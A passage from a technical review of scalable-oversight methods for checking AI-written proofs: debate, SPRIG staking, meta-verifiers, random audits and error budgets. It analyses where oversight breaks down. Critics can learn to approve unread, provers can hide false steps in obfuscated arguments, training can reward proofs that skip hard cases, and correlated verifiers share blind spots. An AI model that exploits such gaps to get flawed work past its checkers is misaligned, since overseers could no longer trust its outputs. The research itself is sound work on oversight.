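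Verifiers can also make these mistakes when they see the whole proof. Mahdavi and colleagues gave their verifier full proofs with one step highlighted at a time, and it still rejected most of the correct ones.

### Arguing over answers and narrowing a dispute

None of these experiments with language models requires the two sides to narrow a dispute from a claim to one of its subclaims, and then to a single step. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the judge rules on a whole answer. The debaters in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argue over whether a model's response contains an error, which is closer to proof checking, but the verdict again covers the whole response. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also studies free-form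 debate.

Another group had models work together to find the crux of their disagreement instead of trying to win. Non-expert models then identified the truth 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This suggests that narrowing a disagreement can help, but a cooperative search may not work when one side is trying to hide an error. The 2019 and 2020 experiments with human debaters narrowed disputes to one claim at a time, but their write-ups don't include the judges' accuracy.

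There is therefore little evidence on whether a critic can choose the right subclaim several times in a row. If it had a 90% chance of choosing correctly in each round, it would reach the false step in 73% of three-round disputes and 35% of ten-round disputes. A critic that rejects most wrong solutions after reading them once might still often miss the false step in a long dispute.

None of these studies compares debate with checking every step of the same proofs. The error rates for debate come from programs, puzzles and final answers, while those for AI verifiers come from written proofs graded by experts. A lower error rate for one method could therefore reflect easier tasks or stronger models rather than a better method. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other ways of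 supervising AI systems, and they propose a common benchmark.

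## Whether training produces opponents who dispute honestly

A critic that is able to find an error may still not point it out, and if only disputed subclaims are checked, the error then remains. Developers train critics with rewards, and under some reward schemes a critic earns more reward by approving everything, or objecting to everything, than by reading the proof.

### What a critic gains by reading

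Suppose a critic earns 20 points for rejecting a flawed proof and loses 5 for rejecting a correct one. Reading a proof costs it 1 point of effort. If it reads, it catches 75% of flawed proofs and never rejects a correct one. It can also accept a proof unread, which earns nothing, or reject it unread. If a share e of the proofs are flawed, its average earnings per proof are

reading: 20 × 0.75 × e − 1 = 15e − 1

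rejecting unread: 20e − 5(1 − e) = 25e − 5

| Share of proofs that are flawed | Reading | Rejecting unread | Accepting unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.85 | −4.75 | 0 |

Reading the proofs is the critic's best choice only if between about 7% and 40% of them are flawed. Below 7%, the critic does best by accepting everything. If the prover improves, the critic may therefore stop reading, and nobody will notice if the prover starts making errors again. To make reading worthwhile when 1% of proofs are flawed, the reward for catching a flawed proof would have to rise from 20 points to more than 133.

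Without the penalty for false rejections, rejecting without reading is a better strategy than reading, at any error rate. A critic that earned points for every objection, right or wrong, would have even less reason to read.

Effort does not lower a language model's reward in training unless developers penalise long answers. But careful reading is hard to learn when errors are rare. If 1% of proofs are flawed, a careful critic and one that accepts everything receive different rewards on only about one proof in 133. Developers can plant more errors in the training proofs, though planted errors may not resemble the ones a strong prover makes.

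In a zero-sum debate, the critic loses whenever the judge accepts the proof, so it gains nothing by staying silent. But if the proof is correct, the critic can win only by persuading the judge to uphold a false objection.

### Staking money on a proof

SPRIG, short for Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering, makes both sides risk money. Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts*, designed it to run on a blockchain without a central institution. The rules are as follows:

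1. A claimer posts a proof sketch, a list of statements that together imply the theorem, and locks up a stake.
2. Within a time limit, any skeptic may question one of the statements by locking up a bounty.
3. Anyone may answer with a more detailed sketch of that statement, which requires a new stake, or with a complete proof that a computer can check.
4. Skeptics may question the new sketch in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, only a computer-checkable proof counts as an answer.
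5. If nobody successfully answers a question in time, the claim fails. The skeptic recovers the bounty, and the first skeptic to defeat the claim this way also wins a stake from the claimer. If somebody does answer, the bounty goes to the first person whose answer holds up.

SPRIG doesn't depend on a human judge's opinion of a step, because a program makes the final ruling. It requires formal proofs only for the branches that skeptics pursue. But every statement in a sketch must be written in a formal language, so any of them could differ from what the mathematician meant.

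Carré and colleagues describe several ways to abuse these rules. A skeptic could question every statement to exhaust the claimer, or keep demanding detail to delay a rival's result. A claimer could hide one lemma as hard as the original theorem among intricate lemmas they can already prove, and collect bounties from skeptics who question the wrong ones. Carré and colleagues suggest larger stakes and bounties, suitable deadlines, and limits on proof length and depth as defences, but support them only with informal arguments.

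The hidden lemma causes the same difficulty as an obfuscated argument. Suppose a skeptic knows that one of 64 final steps is false but not which one. The skeptic can question all 64, but loses a bounty on each of the 63 valid steps when the claimer proves them. With a bounty of 5, this costs 315, so it is profitable only if the stake is larger. Questioning every step also forces the claimer to write formal proofs of nearly the whole argument.

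Carré and colleagues mathematically analyze a much simpler game with one claimer, one skeptic and at most two challenges. The claimer knows the probability that their proof is valid. The skeptic knows only that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so on average half of all proofs are valid. If the claimer posts the proof and the skeptic challenges it, the claimer learns whether it is valid and either gives up or replies. The skeptic can then accept the reply or demand a computer check.

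This game has exactly one equilibrium for any given stakes, bounties and benefits from acceptance. In it, each player does as well as possible given their beliefs about the other, and those beliefs match how the other behaves. The claimer posts only if the proof's probability of being valid exceeds some threshold. The skeptic always, sometimes or never makes the first challenge, depending on the amounts at stake.

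The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to its example payoffs. Each bounty and the stake on a reply are 5, and the claimer values acceptance at 10 without a challenge and 40 after one. Only the opening stake varies. Proofs that the claimer chooses not to post count as not accepted.

| Opening stake | Skeptic makes first challenge | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are flawed |
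|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 58% of the time | 97% | 29% | 23% |
| 40 | Always | 80% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | Always | 55% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The skeptic has no reason to challenge if the stake is too small, but too large a stake discourages claimers from posting correct proofs. Carré and colleagues suggest using the smallest stake at which the skeptic always challenges, about 33 in this example.

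Rare errors can still go unchecked. With an opening stake of 40, it is worthwhile for the skeptic to demand a computer check only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 5/(40 + 5 + 5 + 5), or about 9%. To lower that threshold to 1%, the stakes and first bounty would have to total about 495 instead of 50. In equilibrium, exactly one in eleven of the claims the claimer defends with a reply is flawed. If fewer were flawed, the skeptic would stop demanding checks, and claimers could safely bluff more often.

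In this example, the skeptic demands the computer check after 94% of replies. Carré and colleagues expected disputes to reach the check rarely, because the side in the wrong would give up first. A larger stake on the reply would make the skeptic demand the check less often.

The model also leaves out the search for the error. If the proof is flawed, a skeptic who keeps challenging always wins, without having to choose the right step to challenge. The skeptic can't study the proof, and the claimer can produce a formal version of any valid proof at no cost. The analysis is therefore about whether a skeptic will challenge a proof at all. In a one-round version where the skeptic could pay to learn more about the proof, Carré and colleagues found several possible equilibria, which made behaviour hard to predict.

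### A second check on the criticism

Another way to discourage false objections is to have a second model examine them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a verifier for written proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Proofs scored 1 if they were rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw.

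The verifier reads a proof, describes any problems and predicts the experts' score. If the experts' score is s and the prediction is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as it follows the required format. It therefore earns as much for recognising a correct proof as for rejecting a flawed one. But if 99 proofs in 100 deserved a 1 and the other deserved a 0, a verifier that gave them all a 1 would still earn 0.99 on average.

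This reward also has a loophole. Suppose step 39 of a proof is false, but the verifier objects to step 12, which is valid. If it gives the proof a 0, it receives the full reward even though the flaw it named doesn't exist. In a debate, the verifier would lose because the judge would find step 12 valid.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the problems the verifier reports exist and whether they justify the score the verifier gave the proof. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a wholly invented objection could earn nothing even if the verdict was right.

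On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. The meta-verifier's check therefore seems to have improved the reasons the verifier gives without improving its scoring. But the meta-verifier also assigned these quality scores, and the verifier had trained to earn high scores from it, so some of the improvement may reflect what the meta-verifier rewards rather than what mathematicians would consider a better analysis.

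The meta-verifier examines only the objections that the verifier raises. This is easier than searching a whole proof, but it does not expose errors that the verifier missed. Training relies on the experts' scores for those errors.

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train a proof generator, which also had to assess its own proofs. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward was

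0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment)

The generator earns 1 for a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment. If the proof scores 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 for admitting the flaw and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the researchers used its new proofs to train the verifier further. They had the verifier analyse each proof several times and used repeated meta-verification to confirm the problems it reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score, and if no analysis found a genuine problem, it received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

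In the last two rounds of training, this automatic process replaced expert labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no rate of agreement. If every analysis misses the same error, the process labels a flawed proof as correct. In the next round, a verifier that finds the error then loses reward for reporting it.

The final model's criticism of its own proofs was informative on competition problems. Expert graders found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 of its own checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its proof.

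Li and colleagues describe this kind of training as debate-like, but the verifier and generator don't compete for the same reward. The verifier earns its reward by matching the labels and giving good reasons, whether or not the generator succeeds. The results therefore suggest that good labels and a second check can train more honest critics, but they provide little evidence about whether competition alone would do so.

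### An attempt to train both sides

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as opponents in prover-estimator debate. They call this the first full experiment of its kind. The debates were about multiple-choice reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages are often several thousand words long. The prover defended an answer by breaking it into subclaims. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge.

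Both sides started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct value (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover trained after every fifth batch with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Its rewards were meant to train it to find the estimator's mistakes and reach correct answers.

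Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear progress, even though the 8-billion-parameter model trained for four days.

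The clearest degenerate behaviour was in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, where the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had the passage. The prover's subclaims also drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. In a comparison run without training, some debates appeared to have perfect Brier scores only because the estimator gave no valid probability.

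Guan and Hou's abstract also mentions strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their results don't show a prover learning one. They describe two comparison methods, a single model and an ordinary debate with a critic, but give no results for either, so it is unclear whether prover-estimator debate was harder to learn than the alternatives.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into behaviour that models can learn, and they describe the failures as structural, not a result of small models. Their evidence is too weak for such a general conclusion. They themselves list small models, shallow debates, unreliable feedback and incoherent subclaims as likely causes of the failures, and say that larger experiments might test obfuscation better.

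The training also differed from the protocol, in which the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Here, the estimator trained directly on the larger models' labels for subclaims. A limited judge could not supply such labels for the difficult claims that debate is meant to handle. The theorem guarantees soundness only if the estimator has adapted well to the prover, and these estimators had not.

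The results show that giving small models roughly the right rewards can fail even at an early stage. Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge's rulings reliable, then training the estimator on a fixed set of coherent subclaims, then training both sides together, and finally testing obfuscated arguments.

### Honesty against every opponent or only one

If honesty is a best strategy whatever the opponent does, each side's target stays the same throughout training. A debater can therefore practise against a weak or outdated opponent without learning something that stops working when the opponent improves. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues has this property for both sides, but they present no experiments showing that this makes training more stable.

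Their critic may not need training, because an ordinary program can do the sampling. Such a critic doesn't choose whether to check a proof, so it keeps checking even when errors become rare.

In prover-estimator debate, only the honest prover has this kind of fixed target, while the estimator has to keep adapting. For example, if a prover hides its errors in long case analyses, the estimator can learn to give those lower probabilities. The prover may then move its errors to cited lemmas, where the estimator's probabilities are still too high. This cycle could continue without either becoming reliable. Updating the estimator more often can help only if it learns from the updates, which Guan and Hou's estimator did not do reliably.

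SPRIG's equilibrium depends even more directly on what each side expects the other to do. With a stake of 40, the claimer posts a proof only if it has at least about a 45% chance of being valid, because the skeptic always challenges. If the skeptic stopped challenging, the claimer would do better by posting every proof.

Even when honesty is a best strategy against every opponent, lying may get just as much reward against a poor one. Suppose a badly trained critic always disputes the first quarter of a proof. A prover whose only false step is in the third quarter then wins every debate, just as an honest prover would, so training doesn't push it towards honesty. The sampling critic also misses a single false step among 64 in nearly every debate. A prover that can't find a valid proof may therefore get almost as much reward for a flawed one as it would for a valid one, unless developers run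 many debates on each proof.

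## Missed errors and cost compared at a fixed budget

Experiments on debate rarely compare it with a step-by-step check of the same proofs. A calculation with assumed error rates can partly substitute for that comparison by showing how the critic's and the judge's mistakes combine under each method.

### One false step in 64

Take the 64-step proof in which only step 39 is false. When the judge examines a false step, it catches the error with probability d = 0.95. When it examines a valid step, it wrongly rejects it with probability f = 0.01. The critic names one step in every proof, and in a flawed proof it names the false one with probability c = 0.8. These mistakes are independent. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

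Exhaustive checking accepts the flawed proof only if the judge misses the error in step 39 and passes all 63 valid steps. It rejects a correct proof if the judge rejects any of the 64 steps:

false acceptance = (1 − d)(1 − f)^63 = 0.05 × 0.531 = 2.7%

false rejection = 1 − (1 − f)^64 = 47%

Under dispute-only checking, the flawed proof fails if the critic names step 39 and the judge catches the error. A correct proof fails if the judge wrongly rejects the one step it sees:

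false acceptance = 1 − cd = 1 − 0.76 = 24%

false rejection = f = 1%

The formula for dispute-only false acceptance leaves out the 0.2% of flawed proofs that are rejected because the judge wrongly upholds an objection to a valid step. Such mistaken objections matter more under exhaustive checking. There, the judge misses the error in step 39 in 5% of flawed proofs, but rejects almost half of those anyway because it objects to a valid step. Anyone repairing one of these proofs would start at the wrong step.

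| Assumptions | Exhaustive: flawed accepted | Exhaustive: correct rejected | Dispute-only: flawed accepted | Dispute-only: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7% | 47% | 24% | 1% |
| Judge wrongly rejects 0.1% of valid steps | 4.7% | 6.2% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Judge catches 80% of false steps | 10.6% | 47% | 36% | 1% |
| Critic names the false step 95% of the time | 2.7% | 47% | 9.8% | 1% |
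| Proof has 640 steps, one of them false | under 0.1% | 99.8% | 24% | 1% |
| Judge must object to a step twice | 9.7% | 0.6% | 28% | 0.01% |

The accuracy of dispute-only checking depends mostly on the critic, but even with a perfect critic, the judge would accept 5% of flawed proofs, because it misses 5% of errors. With exhaustive checking, accuracy depends mostly on how rarely the judge rejects valid steps. To reject no more than 1% of correct 64-step proofs, the judge could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 6,400. The 640-step row favors dispute-only checking, because it is based on the assumption that the critic finds one false step among 640 as easily as one among 64.

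In the last row, the judge rechecks every step it rejects and fails the proof only if it rejects the same step twice. This takes about 65 rulings on a correct proof instead of 64. Exhaustive checking then has lower rates of both kinds of error than dispute-only checking in the top row. But rechecking helps only if the judge's mistakes are random. A judge that misreads a step because it doesn't know a convention will probably misread it again.

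### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a judge has time for 640 rulings and has 640 proofs to check, 128 of them flawed. Exhaustive checking covers ten proofs and leaves 630 unread. It accepts about four correct proofs and almost never a flawed one. Dispute-only checking covers all 640 and accepts about 507 correct proofs and 31 flawed ones. About 1.2% of the proofs accepted by exhaustive checking are flawed, compared with 5.7% for dispute-only checking.

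This comparison counts only the judge's work. If the critic reads all 64 steps, and reading each step costs 1% as much as a ruling by the judge, a dispute costs as much as 1.64 rulings. The 1% figure is realistic when the judge is a mathematician and the critic is a language model. If both are language models of similar cost, a dispute costs as much as about 65 rulings, so dispute-only checking is slightly more expensive than exhaustive checking and misses more errors. With three critics, the saving disappears once reading a step costs each critic about a third as much as a ruling costs the judge.

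Developers can also spend the budget on the prover. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt 500 competition problems, and trained a controller to decide when the model should check its answer and perhaps change it. Checking every answer raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%. Checking only the 48% that the controller selected gave 76.3%, used 26.8% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) on checking, and turned fewer right answers into wrong ones (1.0% instead of 2.2%). But doubling the length limit for the first attempt, with no checking, gave 76.0% and used 28% fewer tokens in total than selective checking. Many of the original attempts had failed because they reached the length limit. The study scored final answers instead of proofs, but any comparison of checking methods at a fixed budget could overlook the option of allowing a longer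 first attempt.

### Critics that miss the same errors

One way to improve dispute-only checking is to add critics and have the judge rule on every step that any of them names. If three critics each miss 20% of flaws independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of flaws escape all three, and false acceptance falls to 1 − 0.992 × 0.95 = 5.8%. If all three miss the same flaws, it stays at 24%.

The table below adds an intermediate case, in which every critic misses the same 10% of the flaws and the other misses are independent. Each critic still misses 20% of the flaws in total. The last column assumes that the critics name different steps of a correct proof.

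| Critics | Flawed accepted: independent misses | Flawed accepted: 10% of flaws invisible to all | Flawed accepted: all misses shared | Correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 14.6% | 24% | 3% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 14.5% | 24% | 8.6% |

In the intermediate case, the correlation between two critics' misses is about 0.44, close to what researchers have measured between AI judges on other tasks. Nearly all the benefit of adding critics comes from the second one, and further critics mainly add false alarms.

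The panel of nine judges that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite comes from a study by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges were models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, they had to decide whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli estimated the number of independent judges that the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

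n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

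People often disagree about such sentences, so the correlation may be different for proofs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. By Kohli's formula, three critics would be worth about 1.7 independent ones if they differed only in seed, and about 2.0 if they were different models. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than the column for independent misses suggests.

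The critic may also share blind spots with the prover. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open mathematical problems, at first used the same model to write and check proofs, in separate calls so that the verifier didn't see the prover's working. The verifier still often missed subtle flaws, so *QED* switched to a more independent one. The paper gives no error rates. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measures the effect on questions about medical images. For all six models tested, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced the answer itself. A verifier that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

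In mathematics, the strength of the prover may matter as much. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-5 was better at criticising its own work than Gemini's. All three verifiers tested found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models.

Repeated readings by one model can still miss errors. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts a proof only after five clean passes by its verifier. Its developers expected a few more runs to catch any critical error that the verifier had missed. However, the verifier that Kong and colleagues trained still accepted 15% of flawed proofs when eight readings had to agree.

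In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B read each of 200 solutions to reasoning exercises up to 241 times, and each time find the first error or say that there was none. A single reading was right 51.6% of the time on average, and a vote over all 241 was right 51.0% of the time. On 90 of the 200 solutions, the model gave the same answer every time. Voting removes random mistakes, but it can make a systematic mistake more consistent.

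Gutiérrez (2025) is more hopeful, and argues in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* that connecting imperfect models so that they criticise one another is a better way to achieve reliability than perfecting a single model. This can help only with errors that at least one of the models can detect.

### Auditing undisputed steps at random

To look for errors that every critic misses, a judge can check some undisputed steps at random. Suppose the critic names a valid step and the judge picks eight of the other 63. The chance of catching the error in step 39 is 8/63 × 0.95, or about 12%. Since the critic misses the flaw in only 20% of flawed proofs, these audits lower false acceptance from 24% to about 22%. But they also give the judge eight more chances to reject a valid step, so false rejection rises from 1% to 8.6%. To catch half of the flaws that the critic misses, the judge would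 have to audit 34 steps, as one would expect from the limits on sampling that Li and colleagues proved.

Audits are more useful for measuring how often the method fails. Suppose 20 of 100 accepted proofs contain a hidden flaw. Auditing eight steps in each proof would find 2.4 of the flaws on average, and at least one of them 92% of the time. Developers would then know that critics were missing flaws and could study the ones the audit found. Alternatively, the judge could check every step of 12 randomly chosen proofs. This would take 768 rulings instead of 800, find almost as many flaws on average, and give a complete verdict on each of the 12.

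The choice must be random because a system that never checks what it accepts can't detect when it starts accepting more errors. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) builds random checks into an algorithm. A verifier that uses few resources gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a reliable verifier that uses more resources. It also sends the reliable verifier a small random share of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. After each verdict from the reliable verifier, the system adjusts the thresholds to bring its error rates closer to chosen targets.

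Kiyani and colleagues prove that this keeps both error rates near their targets whatever the quality of the cheap verifier, but the guarantee needs many examples. If the system sends 10% of its confident decisions to the reliable verifier and has seen 10,000 wrong answers, the theorem allows the false acceptance rate to exceed its target by about 10 percentage points (at 95% confidence and a step size of 0.05). After a million wrong answers, the allowed excess falls to about one point. Both error rates are averages over all answers, so we can infer little from them about a particular proof.

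The experiments used small Sudoku puzzles and final answers to mathematics problems, not proofs. On Sudoku, sending every move to the reliable verifier solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 calls per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 calls, or 46% fewer. Using only the less reliable verifier solved 33.6%. The reduction in calls was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, which most resemble research. The less reliable verifier's scores were less decisive on these problems, and the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 calls per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 calls.

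### Closer checks on suspicious steps

Wang and colleagues' system, FaithSieve, checks written proofs selectively. A language model breaks each proof into small inferences and scores how suspicious each one looks. The system picks the earliest suspicious inference and up to six before it, writes down exactly what each one claims, and translates those claims into Lean. If another check finds that the translation keeps the meaning, the system tries to prove or refute the claim in Lean. It treats a failed attempt as inconclusive.

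On 350 olympiad-style proofs, the system sent 31.5% of the inferences to these expensive checks. In a sample examined by a human reviewer, the inferences it selected included the earliest error in 23 of 25 flawed proofs (92%). This is encouraging, since the critic in the calculation above finds the flaw only 80% of the time. But GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, and a stronger prover's errors would probably be harder to find.

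The Lean checks mainly reduced false alarms. A single reading by GPT-5.4 rejected 21.6% of the correct olympiad proofs, while FaithSieve rejected 9.2%. Each accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs (4.1%). On 200 proofs from university textbooks, FaithSieve rejected 6.9% of the correct proofs, compared with 16.9% for a single reading, but it accepted 6 of the 70 flawed proofs, compared with 4. FaithSieve was better at finding where a proof first went wrong. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of the olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% for a single reading.

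In a test on 50 problems, the method used about 125,000 tokens per proof, 137 times as many as a single reading, even with Lean restricted to a third of the inferences.

To test whether the extra tokens explained FaithSieve's gains, Wang and colleagues gave other methods similar token budgets, using Qwen3.5-9B and the same 200 reasoning exercises as in the voting test. One method, which resembled debate, picked up to four possible errors, had a challenger and a defender argue over each, and asked a judge to decide. It gave the right answer 55.5% of the time with 83% of FaithSieve's tokens. The vote over 241 readings used as many tokens as FaithSieve and was right 51.0% of the time, while FaithSieve was right 61.0% of the time. At similar budgets, arguing over specific errors therefore worked better than rereading, and formal checks worked better still. These exercises involved arithmetic,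 matching brackets and tracking shuffled objects, so the comparison may not carry over to proofs.

### Finding errors and judging them separately

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, the refereeing tool that found mistakes in the eleven OpenAI preprints. Much as in debate, the work is divided between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text in view. The validator then judges separately whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Unlike the critic in dispute-only checking, the proposer can raise many objections. It also reads the whole proof, so only the validator checks selectively.

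Nie and colleagues set a limit on false rejections and then try to accept as few flawed proofs as possible. They assume that correct solutions to hard problems are rare and that experts will read whatever passes. If a share p of the submissions is correct, experts read

1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (false acceptance)/(1 − false rejection)

proofs for each correct one they receive. If 10% are correct, the illustrative error rates above give about 1.5 proofs for exhaustive checking and 3.2 for dispute-only checking. Exhaustive checking saves the experts time, but it also discards nearly half of the correct proofs. Someone looking for one rare solution might prefer to read the extra flawed ones.

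The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each method accepted with gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues chose this fairly weak model to simulate problems beyond a verifier's own ability.

| Proofs | Limit on false rejection | Vote over 16 readings | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 5% | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
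| First Proof research problems | 0% | 70.5% | 49.6% | 42.2% |
| First Proof research problems | 5% | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| First Proof research problems | 10% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 37.3% |

OSVerify also did better than voting with the same token budget. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and a 5% limit, voting accepted 58.6% of flawed proofs, OSVerify 13.8% and the trained version 5.2%. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 barely changed the results. OSVerify probably did better because judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. On the First Proof problems, the model gave a real error a higher score than a spurious one 90% of the time, but ranked a flawed proof as worse than a correct one only 68% of the time. This supports the idea behind dispute-only checking, that a limited judge does better when someone else has pointed out where to look.

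These results are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested on. When they set the threshold in advance using 100 other correct Putnam solutions, OSVerify accepted 13 of 58 flawed proofs (22%) and rejected 2 of 50 correct ones.

The same paper comes close to directly comparing discussion with piecewise checking. Nie and colleagues tested one verifier in which several copies of a model discuss a solution, and another that checks a proof in self-contained blocks, both on the Hard2Verify proofs.

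| Verifier | Flawed accepted, no false rejections allowed | Flawed accepted, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion between copies | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Discussion, with each error validated | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| Block-by-block check | 100% | 10.4% |
| Block-by-block check, with each error validated | 7.4% | 5.6% |

As in the calculation, checking every part caught more errors but also raised false alarms. Without validation, the block-by-block check could avoid all false rejections only by accepting every proof. The set contains 37 correct proofs, so a 5% limit allows one wrong rejection, and the difference between 100% and 10.4% depends on a single proof. The discussion also didn't narrow a dispute to one step, and the paper doesn't match the two verifiers' costs. Still, the best results came from examining every part and then ruling on each objection separately.

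### Rewards and theorems

The number of missed errors we can tolerate depends on how accepted proofs are used. In training, a model gets a reward for each proof that passes, and the reward only has to favour correct proofs on average. With the illustrative numbers, dispute-only checking rewards 99% of correct proofs and 24% of flawed ones, a difference of 75 percentage points. Exhaustive checking rewards 53% and 2.7%, a difference of 50 points. So as long as its misses are random, dispute-only checking gives the clearer training signal, and it needs one ruling by the judge instead of 64.

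Suppose instead that the critic finds every ordinary error but never notices a missing case, and that a fifth of flawed proofs have a missing case. The false acceptance rate is still 24%, but five out of six flawed proofs that pass now have a missing case. A model trained on the resulting verdicts is repeatedly rewarded for leaving out difficult cases. If an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise contains an ordinary error, it earns an average reward of about 0.43. A proof that skips the hard case earns 0.99, as much as a correct one. As the model learns to skip hard cases, the false acceptance rate could rise from 24% to nearly 100% even though the critic is no worse than before.

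Exhaustive checking prevents this only if the judge notices the missing case. A verifier can also learn the wrong thing from its training labels. An error proposed in a flawed proof may be imaginary, and training on it as a real one rewards false criticism. When Nie and colleagues trained their validator without first screening these proposed errors, the share of flawed proofs it caught was 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points lower, depending on the test.

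A theorem that other mathematicians build on needs a much lower error rate. If 20% of submissions are flawed, 5.7% of the proofs that pass dispute-only checking are flawed. A new result that relies on ten of these proofs then has a 44% chance of relying on at least one flawed one, compared with 12% under exhaustive checking. Many of the theorems may still be true, but somebody has to find and repair the flawed proofs. The mathematician Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warned in September 2026 that people who publish AI-generated solutions without verifying them can shift a lot of work onto other researchers.

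### Mixed schemes

One way to combine the methods is to write only the disputed claim in Lean. The critic names a step, someone translates it, and the prover must supply a formal proof, as in SPRIG. If the translation is faithful, Lean checks that step without error, and false acceptance falls from 24% to 20%. The improvement is small because the critic never pointed out most of the missed errors.

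The translation can also go wrong. Two experts reviewed 135 statements that FaithSieve had produced and found 20 that didn't match the original claim. The automatic check of meaning had passed 13 of those 20. Some added assumptions, some weakened the claim and some were trivially true. Lean could also prove the conclusion of a disputed passage without using the flawed step, so Wang and colleagues first break proofs into small inferences.

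An example from their paper shows how narrow a formal check can be. A proof derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then concluded that a = 4/3. Lean confirmed that this conclusion was false. The paper's written explanation gives the correct value as 4/5, but adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The Lean result still holds because it covers only the claim that a isn't 4/3.

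Developers could also use critics from different model families, but having different developers is weak evidence that two critics miss different errors. They could instead test candidate critics on proofs with known flaws and choose those whose misses overlap least. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a related approach for factual claims, which estimates when a panel of judges is likely to miss the same error and checks the panel's riskier acceptances against evidence.

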